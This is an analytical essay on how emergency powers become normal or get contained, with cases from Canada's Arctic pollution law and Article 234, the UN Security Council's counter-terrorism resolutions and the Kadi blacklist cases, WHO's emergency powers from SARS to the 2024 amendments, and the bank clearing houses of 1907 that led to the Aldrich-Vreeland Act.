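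Prime Minister Pierre Trudeau presented the Arctic Waters Pollution Prevention bill on April 8, 1970. It covered waters up to a hundred nautical miles from land. O'Brien and Chapelli, in *The Law of the Sea in the "Canadian" Arctic*, set out the powers it gave the government, which could:

- forbid ships to discharge waste, and board and inspect them;
- set standards for hulls, equipment, crews and cargo, and turn away ships that fell short;
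- require a pilot or an icebreaker escort, or close an area in certain seasons or ice conditions;
- seize offending ships and their cargoes;
- destroy or remove a ship in distress that was leaking waste or seemed likely to.

The last of these powers resembled what Britain had done in 1967, but its threshold was much lower than the "grave and imminent danger" required by the treaty adopted the previous November. The other powers went even further, because they applied to ships that had not had an accident.

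The bill is also a less clear case of emergency action than the bombing. No tanker was leaking in the Passage, and regular oil traffic had not begun. Svfrin's *Canada Moves to Stop Arctic Pollution* reported that month that the government nevertheless invoked a "right of self-defence" against pollution. There was a serious argument for acting early. Ice covered much of the area all year, so the government could not rely on tides to clear up a spill as they might elsewhere, and waiting for the first disaster might have ruined hundreds of miles of shore.

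Canada expected a legal challenge and tried to avoid one. The International Court of Justice can decide a dispute only between states that have accepted its jurisdiction. Canada had accepted it in advance for most disputes, but on April 7, the day before Trudeau presented the bill, it filed a reservation excluding disputes over pollution control off its coasts. Canada was also widening its territorial sea to twelve miles, and Svfrin reported that it left that measure open to challenge in the Court. The difference suggests the government was less confident of its legal case for the pollution zone. Trudeau argued that international law had not kept pace with new realities and that Canada would help it develop.

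Reservations of this kind can prevent the Court from ruling on a state's actions. In 1994 Canada excluded from the Court's jurisdiction any disputes over its new measures to protect fish stocks on the high seas. The next year its officers seized a Spanish trawler, the *Estai*, beyond Canada's 200-mile limit. Spain sued, and in 1998 the Court held that it had no jurisdiction because of the reservation.

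On April 15, 1970, the United States replied that international law provided no basis for the zone and that it could "neither accept nor acquiesce" in Canada's claim. This explicit refusal ensured that nobody could later treat American silence as consent. The United States also worried that if Canada set a precedent by controlling pollution a hundred miles out, other countries might claim similar zones for less reasonable purposes, which could obstruct merchant ships and the American navy.

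Canada replied the next day that its legislation was a "lawful extension of a limited form of jurisdiction", and pointed out that American nuclear tests had closed off vast areas of the high seas. Canada told Washington that the law already allowed the zone, while Trudeau told Canadians that the law needed to develop. These positions are hard to reconcile, but a state that hopes to create custom has a reason to take both, because it must claim a right to supply *opinio juris* even when it knows the right is new.

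O'Brien and Chapelli judged the powers appropriate to the stated aim of preventing pollution, but left open whether Canada was also working towards sovereignty over the whole region. Trudeau denied this in 1970, but by the end of 1973 a Canadian government letter had described the waters as internal, which amounts to a claim of sovereignty.

### From the Arctic Act to Article 234

Canada started seeking international recognition straight after passing the Act (Pharand, 1980, *La contribution du Canada au développement du droit international*). Its first attempts failed. The 1972 UN environment conference in Stockholm did not adopt Canada's proposed principle that coastal states could exercise "special authority" beyond their territorial waters. At a shipping conference in 1973, Canada backed a clause allowing stricter standards in exceptionally vulnerable waters. The clause passed in committee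 by 29 votes to 10, but the full conference's vote of 26 to 22 in favour fell short of the required two-thirds majority after the Soviet Union withdrew its support on late instructions from Moscow.

The breakthrough came in private talks during the UN conference that produced the 1982 Law of the Sea Convention. Solski reconstructs these talks from declassified American cables. In 1974 Canada showed it was willing to limit its demand for special powers to icy waters, which made agreement easier because few foreign ships used those waters without the coastal state's help. But the United States wanted the IMO to have a binding say over Canada's standards. Canada would accept only non-binding advice from the IMO, together with compulsory settlement of disputes over whether a standard was reasonable.

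The Soviet Union, which had its own Arctic waters to control, refused to submit its rules to any international organisation. In February 1976 it joined Canada in a proposal that left out IMO review, which surprised the Americans. By April the three delegations had a provisional agreement, and the United States had stopped pressing for review. In exchange it wanted Canada's support for free passage through straits used for international navigation, which mattered far more to its navy. The three governments also agreed to resist similar powers for other vulnerable seas and to keep the article out of public view until late in the conference.

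Their bargain became Article 234. It applies within the exclusive economic zone, where the coastal state controls fish and other resources up to 200 nautical miles from its coast.

| Issue | Canada's claim in 1970 | The 1982 Convention |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from land | 100 nautical miles | Up to 200 nautical miles |
| Waters covered | All the Arctic waters within that distance | Areas with a severe climate and ice for most of the year, where pollution could do major or irreversible harm |
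| Power over ships | Canada alone sets the standards and can close areas | The coastal state sets and enforces pollution rules without IMO approval, but they must not discriminate and must have due regard to navigation and scientific evidence |
| Foreign government ships | Canada can exempt them if it is satisfied with their precautions | Exempt |
| Outside review | None by the International Court of Justice | Compulsory dispute settlement is available |
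| Legal status of the Northwest Passage | Left open | Left open |

Canada obtained most of the practical control it had claimed, over a potentially wider area. In return, it accepted a few limits, which Solski considers weak, and backed the American position on straits. It did not win the broader principle that any coastal state may protect vulnerable waters on its own authority. Canada kept its law despite the American protest. But because the United States had refused to acquiesce, Canada could not simply wait for its claim to become customary law, so it stood to gain from a bargain.

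Article 234 left much open to dispute. The American negotiators knew that "due regard" gave shipping no specific protection, and they considered asking for an assurance that the rules would not in practice impede navigation. It is unclear whether they received one. In 2009 the Canadian government introduced legislation to extend the reach of its Act from 100 to 200 nautical miles, according to the Library of Parliament's *Bill C-3*. In August 2010 the United States sent Canada a diplomatic note about its use of Article 234, and that October Canada told the IMO that the article fully justified its vessel traffic rules in the north.

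Washington's fear of imitation proved partly right. The Soviet Union issued its own statute on the Northern Sea Route, along the Siberian coast, in 1971, and according to Solski the Canadian Act was arguably a motive. In 2013 Russian officials cited rules based on Article 234 when they refused the Greenpeace ship *Arctic Sunrise* a permit. But the three governments largely kept the precedent from spreading beyond icy waters. A coastal state that wants special pollution rules for another vulnerable part of its economic zone must first persuade the IMO that the area needs them.

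## The Security Council and the World Health Organization in crisis

Britain and Canada acted alone and then needed other states to accept what they had done. When an international organisation exceeds its powers, the states that might object are its own members, and some of them may have wanted the action. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the United Nations Security Council began to legislate for every country and added hundreds of names to a blacklist of suspected terrorists. Such legislation became routine, but the Council had to accept limits on the blacklist. In 2003 the World Health Organization (WHO), the UN's health agency, warned travellers away from several cities without the consent of the governments concerned. Two years later its members gave it standing emergency powers.

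### The proportionality theory

In E-International Relations' *International Organizations' Emergency Powers*, the political scientist Christian Kreuder-Sonnen summarises his proportionality theory of why some of these powers last and others shrink. After an organisation takes on a new power in a crisis, two coalitions form. The states and officials who gained freedom of action want to keep the power, and those it harms want to restrict or withdraw it. Both sides appeal to a wider audience of governments, courts and the public, and they argue about whether the power is proportionate. Supporters claim that it is necessary and effective, while opponents reply that it is unnecessary, ineffective or too damaging to rights and legal order.

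On this theory, the speakers' rank and eloquence matter less than the outside conditions that make their arguments believable. The argument that a measure is necessary persuades people who still feel that the crisis is severe and will last, while the argument that it works needs a visible success. Complaints about the harm a measure does carry most weight when it intrudes on widely recognised individual rights. The theory therefore predicts normalisation when fear persists or the measure seems to have worked, and the harm is to something as abstract as state sovereignty, but containment when fear has faded and identifiable people are suffering. An organisation that loses the argument has to make concessions, because it has few means of coercion and depends on others to accept its authority.

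The main rival explanation is the power of member states, and Kreuder-Sonnen (2019) gives good reasons to take it seriously in *International authority and the emergency problematique*. He thinks an international organisation can assume emergency powers only if its most powerful members at least tacitly consent. Those members usually benefit from the new powers, so they have little reason to give them up. They can also block repeal, since many organisations require unanimity or a large majority to change a decision. If member states' power were the whole explanation, nearly all emergency measures would last, and the only exceptions would be cases where a leading state had changed its mind.

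### The Council as legislator

Under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, the Security Council can order measures that bind all member states once it finds a threat to international peace. Before 2001 it generally used this power on particular conflicts, for instance to impose an embargo on one country. Resolution 1373, which it adopted on September 28, 2001 without public debate, concerned terrorism in general. It required every state to criminalise the financing of terrorism, freeze suspects' assets and tighten border controls, and it set no end date for these duties.

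Many of the obligations came from a 1999 treaty on terrorist financing that most states had not yet joined, so the Council was imposing on all states obligations that each had been free to decline. The United States drafted most of the text, with some British help, and Kreuder-Sonnen describes the result as an export of American counter-terrorism law. He quotes Andrés Franco, then Colombia's deputy ambassador on the Council, who asked, "Who would dare to say anything in that moment?" Several international lawyers later concluded that the Council had exceeded its powers. Its permanent members maintained that the Charter covered everything they had done, and no court can annul a Council resolution.

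In 2004 the Council proposed to legislate again, to keep weapons of mass destruction away from terrorists and other private groups. The shock of 2001 was less immediate by then, and this time governments objected openly. Brazil, India, Pakistan and other states argued that the Charter gave the Council no authority to make general laws, that such laws infringed their sovereignty, and that one body should not both write rules and enforce them. Supporters answered that terrorists with such weapons would be the greatest danger to mankind, and dismissed the constitutional worries as "legal niceties". The sponsors changed some of the wording, and the Council, which then included Brazil and Pakistan, adopted Resolution 1540 unanimously.

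The Council legislated again in 2014 and 2017, on people who travel abroad to fight for groups such as Islamic State. By 2014 hardly anyone outside universities objected to the practice, although nobody had amended the Charter or formally granted the Council a power to legislate. Each resolution was binding from the day it passed, and the practice became accepted through repetition.

### The blacklist and the Kadi judgments

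The sanctions list began before the attacks. The Council imposed measures against the Taliban in 1999 and soon extended them to Osama bin Laden and his associates. The list grew quickly after September 2001. A committee of all fifteen Council members decided whom to list, and every state then had to freeze that person's assets and refuse them entry. The committee did not have to disclose its evidence or hold a hearing, and a listed person had nowhere to appeal.

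Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman with assets in Europe, went on the list in October 2001. He could not sue the Council, so he challenged the European Union regulation that applied the sanctions to him. In 2005 the EU's lower court largely deferred to the Council and dismissed his case. In September 2008 the EU's Court of Justice reversed that decision and annulled the regulation as it applied to Kadi, because he had been unable to learn the evidence against him or defend himself. The Court claimed no authority over the Council's resolution. But its ruling left EU governments with conflicting duties, since the UN Charter required them to freeze Kadi's money and EU law forbade this without a fair procedure. Two of those governments, Britain and France, were permanent members of the Council.

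The EU gave Kadi a short summary of the reasons and listed him again. Its judges annulled the new listing in 2010 and rejected the final appeals in 2013.

The Council gave way in stages. In December 2009 it created an Ombudsperson, an independent official who receives listed people's requests for removal, collects information from governments and reports to the committee. At first, any one of the committee's fifteen members could still block a removal. Under a rule the Council adopted in June 2011, if the Ombudsperson recommends removal, the name comes off after sixty days unless all the members agree to keep it or one of them refers the case to the full Council. The committee removed Kadi in October 2012, after the Ombudsperson reviewed his case.

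This constrained only the Council's procedure, and the Council can still blacklist people without a trial. The Ombudsperson cannot force a government to hand over secret evidence, and her office covers only the list for al-Qaida and Islamic State.

### How well the theory explains the difference

The United States and most other permanent members wanted to keep both powers but succeeded with only one. In his summary in E-International Relations, Kreuder-Sonnen argues that state power therefore cannot explain the difference. His theory points to the burden each power imposed and to timing. Resolution 1540 interfered with governments' freedom when fear of terrorism was still intense. The blacklist cut individuals off from their money without a hearing, and the dispute over it peaked between 2006 and 2012, when public fear had receded. In 2009 a Canadian federal court likened the blacklist to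 Kafka's *The Trial*. A few non-governmental organisations began the campaign against it, and a group of states, human rights lawyers and European parliamentarians later supported them.

The theory fits both outcomes, but a difference between the cases favours a modified version of the power explanation. Freezing a bank account requires a legal act by a government or the EU, and a judge can annul that act. Kadi's lawyers could therefore turn to a court whose rulings bound more than two dozen governments, while opponents of Resolution 1540 had no such court. The Council may have given way more because EU states might stop applying its sanctions than because it lost an argument.

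The euro crisis offers a partial check, because the same Court of Justice ruled on another emergency measure. In 2012 an Irish member of parliament, Thomas Pringle, challenged the permanent bailout fund that euro countries had set up for governments close to default. Its loans came with strict conditions, including cuts to welfare and changes to labour law. The Court upheld the fund. Kreuder-Sonnen attributes this to the continuing crisis and the pressure on the judges, which would support his view that people accept a measure more readily while they are still afraid. But the legal questions were different, and most of the fund's opponents had no complaint as simple as Kadi's, that he had never seen the evidence.

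Kreuder-Sonnen himself reports that governments in smaller developing countries used Resolution 1373 to suppress domestic opposition, which qualifies the claim that the resolution did little harm. People there lost rights under national laws, so they had more reason to blame their own rulers than the Council. Harm seems to matter in these disputes only when people can trace it to the organisation.

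Kreuder-Sonnen's accounts of Resolution 1540 differ in emphasis. The 2019 article attributes the resolution's success mostly to the permanent members' institutional power and a favourable political climate, while the summary of his book stresses persuasion. The two accounts are compatible if power explains why the Council could pass the resolution over so many objections, and persuasion helps to explain why the same states later compromised on the blacklist.

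### WHO's response to SARS

WHO has no equivalent of Chapter VII. In 2003 its main legal instrument for epidemics was the International Health Regulations of 1969, which member states had cut back from six diseases to cholera, plague and yellow fever. WHO could issue recommendations about an outbreak only after the affected state had reported it, and could publish only information that the state had approved. States often failed to report outbreaks because they feared damage to their trade and reputation. From the 1990s WHO had quietly monitored outbreaks through internet-based networks of health professionals, but it had no mandate to act on what it learned.

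A new form of pneumonia, severe acute respiratory syndrome (SARS), appeared in southern China in November 2002. It infected 8,096 people in 32 countries and territories and killed 774 of them. The Chinese authorities at first denied the outbreak and withheld information. Kreuder-Sonnen points out that the 1969 Regulations entitled them to withhold it because SARS was not on the list of notifiable diseases.

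WHO learned of the SARS outbreak from unofficial sources. In March 2003 it issued a global alert, and Director-General Gro Harlem Brundtland declared the disease a worldwide health threat. In April it advised people to postpone non-essential travel to Hong Kong and neighbouring Guangdong, and the advice eventually covered ten areas, including Toronto. WHO did not ask the affected governments for permission, and it broke its habit of never rebuking a member by publicly criticising China.

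WHO's travel warnings were not binding. Hanrieder and Kreuder-Sonnen's *WHO decides on the exception?* reports that the affected governments protested in public while working to meet WHO's criteria for lifting the warnings. The advice influenced travellers directly, so a government could not protect its tourist trade by ignoring it. A 2003 Washington Post article compared WHO to a passenger who takes command of a full lifeboat without a vote. The other passengers obey because none of them wants to be the first to refuse.

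WHO's legal position was weak but arguable. Its constitution makes it the "directing and co-ordinating authority on international health work", which could imply a power to warn the public. But under the same constitution, WHO provides emergency aid at governments' request or with their acceptance. Eccleston-Turner and Villarreal (2022), in *The World Health Organization’s Emergency Powers*, find an implied basis for WHO's actions in its constitution but consider it contestable whether governments had accepted such a large extension of its role.

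Member states soon gave partial approval. In May 2003, during the outbreak, the World Health Assembly, in which every member has a vote, asked the director-general to take account of unofficial reports. It also asked her to alert other countries to serious threats after informing the government concerned. By July WHO had declared the outbreak contained.

### The 2005 Regulations

WHO had been trying to revise the Regulations since 1995. Its staff wanted them to cover every international health emergency, but negotiators could not agree on how to identify an emergency caused by a disease nobody had yet seen. After SARS, the staff argued for wider powers by citing the outbreak as an example of the danger and pointing to the apparently successful response. The Assembly adopted new Regulations in May 2005, and they took effect in June 2007. The main proposals predated SARS, so the outbreak is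 better evidence that a precedent can break a deadlock than that it can produce new ideas.

The Regulations replaced the list of diseases with a general category, the "public health emergency of international concern". This is an extraordinary event that threatens to spread disease to other states and may require a coordinated response. WHO may use unofficial reports, though it must normally ask the government concerned to verify them. The director-general decides whether an emergency exists and can declare one even if the affected government objects. The director-general must first consult an Emergency Committee of outside experts but need not follow its advice. In July 2022 Director-General Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus declared an emergency over mpox, a viral disease, although most of the committee's members had opposed it.

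A declaration allows the director-general to issue temporary recommendations, for example on quarantine, vaccination or travel. These lapse after three months unless the director-general renews them.

| Subject | Binding on states | Advisory or voluntary |
|---|---|---|
| Information | Report a possible international emergency to WHO within 24 hours of assessing it; answer WHO's requests to verify unofficial reports | Letting WHO's investigators into the country |
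| Response to an emergency | Respect travellers' dignity and human rights when applying health measures | Following WHO's temporary recommendations |
| Extra restrictions on travel or trade | Notify WHO of measures that significantly disrupt traffic and give a public health reason | Withdrawing a measure because WHO asks the state to reconsider it |
| Preparation | Build and maintain the capacity to detect and respond to outbreaks | Inviting outside experts to evaluate that capacity |

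States face no penalty for breaching the binding duties. During the Covid-19 pandemic many governments closed their borders although WHO had advised against it, and Eccleston-Turner and Villarreal describe a history of states ignoring such recommendations. The recommendations can still have legal effects. Heath (2016) notes in *Global Emergency Power in the Age of Ebola* that a state that follows them has a safe harbour, while one that goes further must justify doing so. He thinks their practical influence on travellers, markets and voters matters more.

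Heath also observes that the Regulations directed WHO's recommendations to governments, whereas in 2003 WHO had addressed travellers directly. He reads this as a modest attempt to roll back what WHO had done during SARS. Hanrieder and Kreuder-Sonnen stress instead that the director-general can now decide, almost alone, when an emergency exists. Each reading is right about part of the text. As in Kadi's case, normalisation and containment happened together, since the members made the power permanent and in the same document attached a committee, a time limit and a narrower audience.

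The Regulations also became binding under an unusual rule in WHO's constitution. Health regulations that the Assembly adopts take effect for every member that does not reject them or enter a reservation by a set date. The members had therefore agreed beforehand that silence would count as consent, whereas after the *Torrey Canyon* bombing lawyers could only guess what other governments meant by their silence.

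### The backlash after the 2009 pandemic

The first test came in April 2009, when a new strain of influenza, known as swine flu, spread from Mexico to the United States. Director-General Margaret Chan declared an international emergency on April 25, and WHO announced a pandemic on June 11. The disease turned out to be no more severe than seasonal influenza.

The announcement forced some European governments to buy large quantities of vaccine that they never used. Hanrieder and Kreuder-Sonnen report that 22 European governments had signed advance vaccine contracts that depended on a pandemic declaration, and that the WHO alert directly activated eleven of these contracts. The governments had made WHO's legally non-binding advice binding on themselves by writing it into their contracts with manufacturers.

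Critics objected to how WHO had reached its decision. In early May it had removed from its website a description of pandemics as causing "enormous numbers of deaths and illness", which left global spread as the test for a pandemic. It had also kept secret the names of all but one of the Emergency Committee's sixteen members, to protect them from outside pressure. WHO published the names in August 2010, after the emergency had ended, and many of the members turned out to have close ties to pharmaceutical companies that had profited from the crisis.

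The Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, opened a public inquiry and reported grave shortcomings. WHO's own Review Committee found no direct evidence that industry had influenced the decisions, and it considered the new wording on pandemics consistent with what WHO had always intended. But it criticised the secrecy and WHO's handling of conflicts of interest. The World Health Assembly endorsed the committee's findings.

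The proportionality theory fits this outcome well. The danger had passed and looked exaggerated in retrospect, and taxpayers could see what the response had cost. Member states left WHO's power to declare emergencies untouched, so E-International Relations may overstate the change when it presents the episode as a rollback with several restrictions on WHO's authority. The clearest change was greater openness. When an Emergency Committee met to consider Ebola in August 2014, WHO published the names of the committee's members along with its recommendations, as Hanrieder and Kreuder-Sonnen noted that month in Völkerrechtsblog's *The WHO’s new emergency powers* (2014).

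Nobody outside WHO could have forced even these changes. Eccleston-Turner and Villarreal explain that international organisations have immunity in national courts and that the International Court of Justice hears contested cases only between states. Kadi faced the same obstacle and got round it by challenging the EU regulation that implemented the Council's order. A Toronto hotel that lost its guests in 2003 could not do this, because the travellers had chosen to stay away and there was no legal act for a judge to annul.

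### The emergency trap

Hanrieder and Kreuder-Sonnen use the events of 2009 to warn of a more general problem they call the emergency trap. Once an organisation holds emergency powers, it can more easily treat the next problem as an emergency. It also has more reason to do so, because people expect it to act and a declaration extends its influence. Each emergency can then make the next one more likely. They think international organisations are especially exposed because they face weaker checks from parliaments, courts and the press than democratic governments do.

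The main evidence for this argument is WHO's response to the swine flu pandemic, but that response has another plausible explanation. In April 2009 nobody knew how deadly the new virus would be, and WHO had spent years preparing for a severe influenza pandemic. It might have raised the alarm under the old rules too.

WHO's later conduct is evidence against the trap. It declared eight international emergencies between 2009 and the end of 2024, which hardly suggests that it could not stop declaring them. In 2014 it declared one over Ebola in West Africa more than four months after Guinea had reported the outbreak. According to emails that the Associated Press obtained, senior officials considered a declaration "a last resort" and feared that the affected countries would see it as a hostile act. The epidemic killed more than 11,000 people. The criticism over swine flu may have made WHO too cautious,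 though worries about relations with the affected governments could alone explain the delay.

The evidence is better for a milder form of the trap, in which an emergency power spreads to matters beyond the immediate danger. In April 2021 the director-general used the temporary recommendations on Covid-19 to urge states to regulate markets that sell live animals and discourage trade in wild ones. This may have been sound advice for preventing a future pandemic, but as Eccleston-Turner and Villarreal observe, it addressed a structural problem that the rules on temporary recommendations do not explicitly cover.

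The main reply to the warning is that assertive action can save lives, which Kreuder-Sonnen himself accepts. He writes in E-International Relations that WHO's intervention against SARS may have saved lives, and cites the "2014 Ebola fiasco" as a sign of the harm a less assertive approach can do. He had earlier judged the Ebola response more favourably, writing with Hanrieder in August 2014 that WHO was performing well.

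The evidence that WHO's measures worked against SARS is stronger for some than for others. In its global alert, WHO told hospitals everywhere to look for a disease they could otherwise have mistaken for ordinary pneumonia. Isolating patients worked well because people with SARS rarely infected others before falling ill themselves. The travel warnings came later and caused most of the economic damage, and their effect on the spread of the disease is less certain. Even so, the success of the overall response helped to justify all the measures when WHO's members wrote the new Regulations.

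Hanrieder and Kreuder-Sonnen suggest dividing WHO's powers rather than abolishing them. One body would decide whether an emergency exists and another would choose the measures, so that neither could give itself emergency powers. Under the Regulations, the director-general does both. The director-general must consult the Emergency Committee and the affected state, which the political scientist Adam Kamradt-Scott considers a significant check. Hanrieder and Kreuder-Sonnen call this duty a very weak check because the director-general can overrule both.

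Separating the decisions would not remove the difficulty Heath identifies. Medical expertise cannot settle whether a situation justifies extraordinary power, because that is a political question. An expert committee that answers yes or no can therefore be attacked by scientists who dispute the evidence and by governments that dispute its right to decide. Heath's remedies include "forced dissent", a procedure that would build disagreement into the decision.

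### The 2024 amendments and the states that rejected them

After Covid-19, many governments complained that WHO had been too slow. On June 1, 2024, the World Health Assembly amended the Regulations again. The director-general can now declare a "pandemic emergency", a higher level of alert, when an event has become a pandemic or is at high risk of becoming one. The amendments also commit states to closer cooperation, including on access to medicines.

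Some governments had initially proposed going much further by deleting the word "non-binding" from the definition of WHO's recommendations, which would have obliged states to follow them. Negotiators dropped this change, so WHO can still only issue non-binding recommendations, even in a pandemic emergency.

States had until July 19, 2025 to reject the amendments. The day before the deadline, the American health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., and the secretary of state, Marco Rubio, formally did so. The US health department's announcement, *The United States Rejects Amendments to International Health Regulations* (2025), claimed that the new text would let WHO "order global lockdowns", a power the text does not give it. Health Policy Watch's *US Rejection of International Rules on Health Threats Is Based on Inaccuracies* reported that the head of WHO and Lawrence Gostin, a law professor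 who had helped to draft the Regulations, disputed the American claims. Kennedy and Rubio might have made a better argument by pointing to the pressure that non-binding advice can create, which Toronto experienced in 2003 and European treasuries in 2009.

Italy and Israel also rejected the amendments. Policy Circle counts eleven rejections among the 196 states parties to the Regulations. South Centre (2025), a policy organisation of developing countries, called rejection misguided and said the other governments had acted mainly to assert national sovereignty over health security. Britain reviewed the text during the period and accepted all of it.

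The amendments took effect for most parties on September 19, 2025. A state that rejected them remains bound by the earlier version, so members now have different duties. The opt-out rule still favoured the new text, because a government that did nothing accepted it. The Pandemic Agreement, a separate treaty that the Assembly adopted in May 2025, instead binds only the states that ratify it.

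## The Panic of 1907 and the Federal Reserve

Private bankers in the United States spent half a century developing emergency measures before Congress created a public institution to take them over, whereas WHO already existed when its members gave it emergency powers. The country had no central bank between 1836 and 1913, so associations of banks called clearing houses supplied emergency credit during panics, in a form that may have been illegal. In the Panic of 1907, the financier J. P. Morgan also decided which firms to rescue. Congress authorised an official emergency currency in 1908 and founded the Federal Reserve in 1913. In 2010, Congress took back part of the Federal Reserve's emergency power because of how the Fed had used it in 2008.

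### How banks made emergency money

A bank keeps only part of its depositors' money as cash and lends or invests the rest, so even a sound bank can run out if too many depositors want cash at once. Nineteenth-century banks also needed cash to pay one another. When a customer of Bank B deposited a cheque drawn on Bank A, Bank A owed Bank B the amount. The members of a clearing house brought these cheques to one place each day, set the debts against each other and paid only the difference. If A owed B $100 and B owed A $300, B paid A $200.

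In a panic, a bank needed the same cash for its depositors. The New York Clearing House therefore let members settle with loan certificates instead. The procedure appears in Hoag (2016), in *Clearinghouse loan certificates as interbank loans in the United States, 1860–1913*, and in the Yale New Bagehot Project's *United States*. For an imaginary member bank it would have gone like this:

1. The members vote that the panic is serious enough, and a loan committee of bank officers takes charge.
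2. The bank pledges securities worth $100,000 to the committee and receives certificates for $75,000.
3. At that day's settlement the bank owes other members $75,000. It pays them in certificates, which they must accept in place of cash.
4. The bank keeps $75,000 in cash that it would otherwise have paid out, and can give it to depositors.
5. Until the bank redeems the certificates, it pays interest, usually at 6 or 7 per cent a year, to whichever members hold them.
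6. When its cash recovers, the bank redeems the certificates and gets its securities back.

If a borrowing bank failed and its securities did not cover the debt, all the members shared the loss. Hoag points out that the lender was the member that had to take a certificate when it was owed cash, not the clearing house. Banks tolerated lending to their rivals because a run on one bank could spread to the rest.

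In May 1884, the New York Clearing House examined Metropolitan National Bank, which had closed after a run, and issued it loan certificates so that it could reopen. Metropolitan took $7 million of the $24.9 million in certificates that the clearing house issued during the panic. The bank became insolvent the following month, but the panic hardly spread beyond New York.

### Why the authorities tolerated the certificates

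Congress had taxed state-chartered banks' notes at 10 per cent to drive them out of circulation. Clearing houses did not pay this tax on their loan certificates, and if the certificates counted as banknotes, not paying it was unlawful. James Cannon, a former clearing-house chairman, argued that the certificates were legal because the National Bank Act of 1864 recognised "clearing-house certificates" as lawful money. But the Act referred to certificates backed by coin or other lawful money on deposit, whereas loan certificates were backed by pledged securities. Cannon's better argument was that the certificates passed only between banks. For that reason, the Comptroller of the Currency, who regulated national banks, regarded them as "duebills", or IOUs.

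That argument failed once the public began to use the certificates. In 1893 clearing houses in some smaller southern cities issued them in small denominations, and by 1907 the practice was widespread. Even Willacoochee, Georgia, which had only one bank, had a clearing house. *Clearing House Currency* (Timberlake 2014) cites the Harvard economist A. Piatt Andrew, who described the emergency money of 1907 as "issued without the sanction of law" but thought it had doubtless prevented a great many bankruptcies.

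A. Barton Hepburn, a former Comptroller, believed that all the substitutes for cash in 1893 had been illegal except the large certificates. He still wrote that the government "wisely forbore to prosecute", because the money had kept business going and nobody had lost by it. Regulators would normally have taken over a single bank that stopped paying out cash, but they were similarly lenient when all the banks in a city agreed to stop. Closing every bank in a city would have deepened the panic, and the government had no other lender to offer. But this leniency gave the banks no right to issue certificates in the next panic.

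### Morgan and the panic of October 1907

On October 16, 1907, the speculators F. Augustus Heinze and Charles Morse lost heavily trying to corner the shares of a copper company. Depositors ran on the banks linked to the two men. *The Panic of 1907*, by Moen and Tallman, recounts how the New York Clearing House ended the runs by declaring these banks solvent, offering them loans and forcing out their managers.

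The clearing house did not do the same for trust companies, most of which were not members. Trusts competed with banks for deposits but held only about 5 per cent of theirs in cash, against 25 per cent at national banks. The president of Knickerbocker Trust, Charles Barney, was an associate of Morse. Knickerbocker's bank asked the clearing house for a loan on its behalf, but the clearing house refused because it reserved its resources for members. Morgan also refused. On October 22, after depositors had withdrawn nearly $8 million, Knickerbocker stopped paying, and the runs spread to other trusts.

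Morgan then began to organise rescues. On October 24, when the interest rate on overnight loans to stockbrokers reached 100 per cent, he assembled a pool of up to $25 million from the banks to keep the New York Stock Exchange open. *How J. P. Morgan Picked the Winners and Losers in the Panic* (Moen and Rodgers, 2022) compares his decisions with the findings of the committees that examined the applicants for rescue, and with his firm's records of earlier business with those applicants.

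| Applicant | What the examiners found | Earlier dealings with Morgan | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knickerbocker Trust | Morgan's examiners had too little time; its own directors thought it solvent | A large loss on a salmon-canning venture that Knickerbocker had organised | Refused |
| Trust Company of America and Lincoln Trust | A four-hour review of the first and a much longer one of the second | Their representative had helped a Morgan railroad to acquire an important line | Helped |
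| New York Stock Exchange | No committee | His bond business depended on it | Helped |
| New York City | No committee | Two profitable bond issues | Helped |
| Moore & Schley, a brokerage | Too little time for a thorough review | Profitable joint ventures | Helped |

Moen and Rodgers conclude that Morgan relied more on past experience than on the committees. Barney had led investors in the canning venture to expect that a major competitor would join, but it never did. Morgan lost $217,184, and on October 20 he would not even meet Barney. The loss is a plausible motive, but one refusal is weak evidence for their conclusion. It was also the first decision, and Morgan may have become more willing to help after he saw the effects of Knickerbocker's closure. Moen and Tallman give a simpler reason for the refusal, that Morgan's examiner, Benjamin Strong, could not establish whether Knickerbocker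 was solvent. The trust reopened in March 1908 with $2.4 million of new capital, so its condition may not have been hopeless.

Investors seem to have valued a connection with Morgan. Moen and Rodgers found that after the rescues, yields on riskier railroad bonds rose by about 0.16 percentage points if his firm had underwritten them and 0.36 points if another banker had. A higher yield means that investors want more compensation for risk. Moen and Rodgers compared only five bonds in each group, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

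Morgan put very little of his own firm's capital into the rescues, and one of them benefited U.S. Steel, which he had helped to found. The brokerage Moore & Schley was in trouble over its holdings in Tennessee Coal & Iron, and Morgan arranged for U.S. Steel to buy that company, overruling U.S. Steel's finance committee. President Theodore Roosevelt indicated that he would not object, at a moment when the government could hardly refuse. The takeover may have saved the brokerage, but it also removed a competitor of U.S. Steel.

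The clearing house did not authorise loan certificates until October 26. Its banks restricted withdrawals the same day and did not resume normal cash payments until January. Runkel (2022), in *United States*, reports that New York's outstanding certificates peaked at $88 million on December 16. The clearing house eventually issued more than twice as many as in any earlier crisis. Relief came mainly from European gold, which, unlike Morgan's pools and the certificates, added to the supply of cash.

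### The emergency currency of 1908

Morgan was seventy in 1907, and according to Financial History (2015), one reason for reform was that he might not always be there to handle a banking crisis. Legislators could not agree on a permanent system, so in May 1908 Congress passed the Aldrich-Vreeland Act, which the Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond describes as a temporary measure.

The Act turned the clearing-house method into law. Holdsworth explains in *Emergency Measures Of 1914* that ten or more national banks in neighbouring areas could form a currency association if they had enough capital. A member pledged securities or short-term business debts to the association and received government-printed banknotes worth, in most cases, up to 75 per cent of the collateral's value. The member banks were jointly liable for the notes. Customers could legally spend them, which removed the earlier doubt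 about the legality of small certificates.

Congress added limits that the clearing houses had lacked. It capped the currency at $500 million and taxed it at 5 per cent a year, rising every month to a maximum of 10 per cent, to make banks withdraw the notes promptly. The Act would expire on June 30, 1914, and also set up the National Monetary Commission to study a lasting reform.

Banks did not use the currency for six years. In December 1913 Congress extended the Act until June 1915 and lowered the tax, because the new Federal Reserve was not ready to open. Without the extension, the Act would have lapsed about a month before the First World War began. When war broke out, European investors rushed to sell American securities, and the New York Stock Exchange closed. On August 4, 1914, Congress raised the cap to more than $1 billion. Over the next 28 weeks the Treasury supplied $386 million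 in emergency notes, of which at most $363 million circulated at one time.

Banks did not restrict withdrawals generally, as they had in 1907. The notes were probably a large part of the reason, but New York's clearing house also issued loan certificates again, and the closure of the exchange reduced the demand for cash. The episode is better evidence for having several measures ready than for the 1908 Act alone. It also shows a drawback of sunset clauses that the French case did not, which is that a power can expire just before it is needed.

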